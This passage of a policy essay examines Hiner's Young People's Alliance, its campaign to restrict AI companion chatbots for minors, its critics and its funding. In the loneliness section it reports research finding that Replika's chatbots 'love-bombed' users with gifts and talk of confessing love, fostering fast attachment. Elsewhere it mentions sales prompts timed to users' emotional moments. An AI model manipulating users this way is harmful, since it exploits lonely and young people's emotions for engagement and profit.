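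ITIF also thinks legislators are wrong to apply the approach that failed with social media to chatbots, which directly challenges the way Hiner links the two. But it agrees that recent child suicides, shootings and radicalization show a need for effective chatbot rules.

*The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, argues that a ban would deprive minors of benefits. Young people use companions for advice, emotional support and practice with social skills, at any hour and with less pressure than in person. Most treat them as tools rather than friends, according to ITIF.

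Hiner's side can answer that a tutor or coach does not need to pretend to have feelings. That answer works for algebra lessons, but less well for a shy teenager who wants to rehearse a difficult conversation with a chatbot playing a friend, because the pretense makes the practice useful. In a note to lawmakers, Public Citizen acknowledges that children who already rely on companions may be at risk if they lose access overnight, and it recommends a gradual wind-down for existing users.

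### Loneliness and disclosures

There is fairly good evidence that companions can relieve loneliness in the short term. The American Institute for Boys and Men's *Synthetic companions, real risks* cites studies in which users reported less loneliness and found it easier to express emotions. The evidence is strongest for brief, structured support that helps people return to real relationships. This is compatible with Hiner's view of companions as a crutch, since he accepts that they help temporarily.

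Research also supports his claim about love-bombing. Chow cites a 2023 study that found Replika's chatbots tried to speed up relationships by "giving presents" and starting conversations about confessing love. Users became attached in as little as two weeks. Chow also cites research linking the app to addiction and greater social anxiety offline.

It is much less certain whether companions deepen loneliness over time. Lonely and anxious people have more reason to seek out a companion, so finding that users are lonelier or more anxious than others would not show that the app made them so. To test that, researchers would need to randomly assign some people to use companions and follow them for months.

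The case for relying on disclosures is weak. The American Psychological Association warned in 2025 that adolescents may struggle to distinguish a chatbot's simulated empathy from human understanding and are less likely than adults to question its intent. Reminders that a chatbot is a machine could help children who are confused about that, but they do less for children who know it is a machine and are attached to it anyway. If ITIF is right that most young people are not confused, the reminders mostly repeat what they already know. The People-First bill also requires hourly reminders, but combines them with liability and limits on data.

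### Federal preemption and catastrophic risk

Hiner opposes federal preemption, in which Congress blocks states from making or enforcing their own laws. In May 2025, YPA helped lead 77 organizations in opposing a House Republican proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Hiner said in the coalition's announcement, published by Common Sense Media (2025), that the ban would give large technology companies "all the leverage to stop federal legislation". He seems to think that companies facing no state laws would have little reason to accept a national one. In July, the Senate voted 99-1 to remove the proposal.

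Federal pressure has affected state bills anyway. Two Virginia bills on companion chatbots and minors failed in 2026. An interviewee in Tech Policy Press' *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action* said most, if not all, of that session's AI bills had stalled because of concerns about the federal approach and possible repercussions for states.

Hiner took his clearest position on catastrophic risk by signing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which YPA also endorsed. Its 33 principles include a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Other signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Several principles concern children, emotional attachment and addictive design, so Hiner had reasons to sign that were closer to his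 usual work. He does not appear to have argued for the superintelligence ban in his own words.

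## Whom the Young People's Alliance speaks for and who pays for it

Hiner presents YPA as a bipartisan group run by people the same age as those it represents, while conservative critics see a progressive group that depends on wealthy donors. YPA's work on technology has been bipartisan, since elected Republicans sponsored several of the bills it backed. But nearly all its money comes from grants and gifts, and its members have no formal vote on how it is run.

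### Hiner's claim to speak for his generation

UNC-Chapel Hill reported that students took YPA seriously because its organizers were their own age. Hiner told the university that being students gave the founders "better insights" into their generation's problems and let them see where policy no longer fit campus life.

He also said that young people's opinions are not "defined by what youth activists think", which complicates his position because he is a youth activist. A legislator who meets a 22-year-old learns about that person's experience, but not whether others his age want the same law. To speak for young people, YPA needs a reliable way to find out what they think.

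Hiner told Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights that it also needs the "financial backing" that a lone student lacks. His weeks of commuting to Raleigh for HB 644 suggest why, since most students cannot do that during a semester. The companies he wanted to regulate could pay lobbyists to be there all session. A funded group can send someone back every week, read each revision of a bill and keep going after its founders graduate. Hiner's critics ask who pays for that work.

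### The conservative criticism

AFA Action made the fullest case against YPA in an October 2025 article by Aundrea Gomez. Gomez argued that YPA presents itself as nonpartisan while promoting progressive policies, and asked whether it was really an extension of its donors. Townhall, a conservative news site, ran the piece under a harsher title, *The Left's Hidden Youth Activism Machine*. InfluenceWatch, whose publisher is also conservative, is more restrained. It reports that Hiner and Tobin began by opposing Republican measures in the state legislature.

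YPA describes itself differently. Its mission statement on Idealist, a nonprofit jobs site, says that it develops "bipartisan policy" on overlooked youth issues.

InfluenceWatch has a point, because the founders' first bill was a response to Republican limits on Governor Cooper's powers. But such a bill would also have restrained a Democratic majority facing a Republican governor. By 2023 YPA was working with McNeely, a Republican, so its origins are weak evidence of how it behaves now.

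The January 6 Project says on its website that it has worked with the Young People's Alliance (YPA) on student outreach since August 2022, according to InfluenceWatch. The project's name refers to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol by supporters of Donald Trump, and many Republicans would probably see the partnership as a sign of hostility. What the two groups did together is unclear.

That October, YPA helped sponsor a talk at Duke by Michael Steele, a former chairman of the Republican National Committee, according to *Democracy Day* (2022), an event page from Polis, the university's politics center. Steele was by then an analyst for MSNBC, and InfluenceWatch connects him with the Lincoln Project, an anti-Trump group. His visit shows that YPA would host a Republican, but a Trump supporter at Duke might not have felt represented by him. McNeely's sponsorship of YPA's main bill is better evidence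 of bipartisanship because he was a serving Republican legislator.

AFA Action also criticizes Democracy Day, the campus voting event through which YPA reached many of its students. It notes that Stanford's event included a discussion of the "Rise of the Far Right", but does not show that YPA chose the topic. At Duke, YPA and a student voting group led the event together, and Steele was one of the speakers.

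AFA Action also complains that two YPA board members founded youth groups in Georgia and Kentucky that emphasize diversity programs and LGBTQ initiatives. This may reflect the circles YPA recruits from. But YPA's 2024 tax filings list ten directors besides its paid officers, and AFA Action does not link either founder to any decision YPA made.

### Whether its policies are progressive

According to AFA Action, YPA supports zoning reforms that would replace single-family neighborhoods with multi-unit buildings. AFA Action objects that this invites government control over local development, and says it would be better to "cut red tape". But a rule that allows only one house on a lot is itself red tape. If a city drops the rule, an owner can build a duplex or leave the house as it is. AFA Action's objection that such reforms can weaken community choice is more convincing, because neighbors lose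 some power to keep the duplex out. This disagreement does not divide neatly into left and right.

The charge about technology is weaker. AFA Action says the fine print of the rules YPA supports would give the government access to vast amounts of personal data, but it does not name a bill. It compares the rules to the Patriot Act, the surveillance law passed after the September 11 attacks. HB 644 limited what companies could do with minors' data and did not give the state access to users' profiles. Age checks for AI companions do raise a privacy problem, but mainly because of the data companies would collect.

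Conservatives have also backed much of this agenda, though AFA Action does not mention their support. American Compass and Family Policy Alliance joined YPA in calling for limits on AI companions, and Republican senators sponsored the GUARD Act and the North Carolina chatbot bill that Hiner supported.

Its question about who decides what counts as "manipulative corporate practices," the consumer or the bureaucrat, is harder to answer. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's Republican chairman, had a similar worry. Hiner's side can point to clear cases, such as Replika's sales prompts at emotional moments, but a law also has to cover the unclear ones.

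### The money

YPA is legally two organizations. The Young People's Alliance Education Fund is a 501(c)(3) charity that can do only limited lobbying. Its sister group, a 501(c)(4) called the Young People's Alliance, can lobby without that limit, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts. The two share staff.

The charity's gifts and grants grew from $7,500 in 2022 to $79,000 in 2023 and about $445,000 in 2024, according to its tax filing as republished by Siviq, a site that compiles nonprofit data. The advocacy group took in another $278,000 in 2024, according to its own filing, also on Siviq. Together they had income of about $735,000 that year and saved nearly half of it.

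The filings divide most of that income among four programs:

| Organization | Work in 2024 | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education Fund | Voter registration and student organizing | $320,870 | $150,129 |
| Education Fund | Research and coalitions on technology, including AI companions | $125,000 | $86,869 |
| Advocacy group | Campaigning for technology laws | $58,200 | $71,045 |
| Advocacy group | "American Dream" economic policy and organizing | $200,000 | $73,382 |

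Technology work accounted for about a quarter of the income and about two-fifths of the program spending, although shared payroll makes the split approximate. The $125,000 is the money most clearly tied to AI in these accounts. It supported research, a brief in a technology lawsuit and expert testimony in litigation. The filing does not include the donor's name.

Hiner was still a student in 2024, when the two organizations paid him a combined $32,043 for about 30 hours of work a week. Smithing, who worked full time across both, earned about twice as much.

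Among YPA's donors, AFA Action concentrates on the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, which pools money from foundations and other backers to support youth groups. When the fund launched, it offered one-year grants of $25,000 to $200,000, according to Omidyar Network's *First of Its Kind Fund to Power Youth Leadership in Responsible Technology*. In August 2023 it gave $2 million to 26 groups, including YPA's charity. Hopelab's *Young Leaders in Technology Granted $2 Million* (2023) lists 14 backers. They include Omidyar Network, set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, the Hewlett Foundation, and the Archewell Foundation of Prince Harry and Meghan Markle. Archewell was a founding member and sat on the advisory committee, according to its *Youth Leaders Changing the Future of Technology*.

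YPA's share of that round is not public. Since the charity received only $79,000 from all donors in 2023, its grant was probably well below the maximum.

The fund renewed its support in February 2025, when it gave 18 groups $2.4 million in grants of $50,000 to $125,000, according to Susan Crown Exchange's *RT Youth Power Fund Selects New Cohort of Youth Leaders* (2025). It chose YPA again in April 2026, in a $1.9 million round of grants of $50,000 to $100,000 for 24 groups. The first two announcements described YPA as a student organizing group working in North Carolina and on Capitol Hill. The third, from the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund (2026), described its work entirely in terms of AI and "policies that put our humanity first".

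AFA Action may have picked the wrong donor, because the charity's largest grant in 2024 probably didn't come from the Youth Power Fund. The grant was more than $200,000, according to Impala's nonprofit database entry *YOUNG PEOPLES ALLIANCE EDUCATION FUND*, and made up over two-fifths of the charity's income for the year. The Youth Power Fund didn't offer any group that much in the rounds it announced.

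Impala also lists the Boston Foundation, Third Way and NextGen Climate Action as 2025 funders. Third Way is a center-left think tank, and the Democratic donor Tom Steyer founded NextGen. If the listing is right, their funding would be better evidence than Archewell's for the charge that Democratic-leaning money supports the Alliance. But Impala gives no amounts, and the grants may have paid for nonpartisan work such as registering voters.

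### Whether donors set the agenda

The timing suggests that donors did not give YPA its cause. Hiner was campaigning against personalized feeds when there was almost no funding for that work. McNeely filed HB 644 in April 2023, four months before the Youth Power Fund announced its first grants, and the charity had raised only $7,500 the year before.

The case is less clear for AI. The fund listed responsible AI among its grantees' subjects in 2023, and Hiner and Tobin were lobbying on chatbots by the summer of 2024. Omidyar Network says it supports groups addressing how AI companions affect children and teens. YPA's partner in the Replika complaint, Encode, received grants from the same fund in 2023 and 2025. Funders who cared about AI may have made it easier for YPA to move into the subject, though AI companions were also a natural next step for a group already worried about addictive design.

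Donors can shape a movement without instructing anyone, because they choose which groups grow. If one student group wants to keep minors away from AI companions and another doesn't, a foundation that worries about companions will probably fund the first. Both groups may be sincere, but only the funded group will be able to pay staff to visit legislators.

The fund has tried to share this power by giving four former grantees seats on its steering committee, though YPA was not one of them. Some of its choices lean left. The 2023 grantees included Gen-Z for Change, which says it works for progressive change, and the Seattle Student Union, which campaigns for abortion rights.

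Pinterest, a social media company that helped pay for the 2025 and 2026 rounds, also fits poorly with the idea of a coordinated progressive campaign. HB 644 would probably have restricted how Pinterest recommends posts to minors, so either the company's funding gave it little control over YPA's positions or it did not object to them.

### What members and other young people want

In 2024 neither organization collected dues, and both told the tax authorities that they had no members with power to elect the board or approve its decisions. Many nonprofits work this way, but it weakens Hiner's comparison with AARP, whose members at least pay dues. Student members who dislike YPA's position on AI companions can leave but cannot vote to change it.

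Students have informal influence through their chapters, and Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights reported that more than 30 students were leading work on policies that interested them. Tobin traced the national platform to listening sessions, but the advocacy group's 2024 filing describes a more centralized process, in which YPA researched economic issues and created the platform "as a basis for future organizing". Both accounts could be true if staff wrote the platform after listening to students.

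YPA talks to many people outside its membership. The charity reported conversations about civic engagement with 28,000 students in 2024 and 7,500 students at its events. AFA Action quotes a larger claim of 60,000 students reached through "in-person mobilizations". Talking to students about voting does not show that they agree with YPA about chatbots.

Polling supports part of YPA's platform. *Leading with Hope, Not Fear* (Beschloss, 2026) reports a Harvard Youth Poll in which corruption in government and affordability were the leading issues for the 2026 midterms among Americans aged 18 to 29, and only 9 percent thought the country was heading in the right direction. Affordability is one of YPA's three themes, and although corruption is not, Hiner's complaint that young people had "no control" over their democracy comes from a similar frustration.

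These results do not show whether young people want the AI laws that Hiner supports. A student can worry most about rent and still want to keep 14-year-olds away from AI companions. In a useful poll, respondents would say whether they support the ban itself, and whether they would still support it if they had to prove their own age to use a chatbot. The poll would also need to include people who did not go to college, whom a campus organization rarely meets.

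YPA should include teenagers too. It has done some work in high schools, but most of its members are college students and therefore adults, who would keep their access to companions under the ban. The 15-year-olds who would lose access are too young to vote, and most are too young to join a campus chapter.
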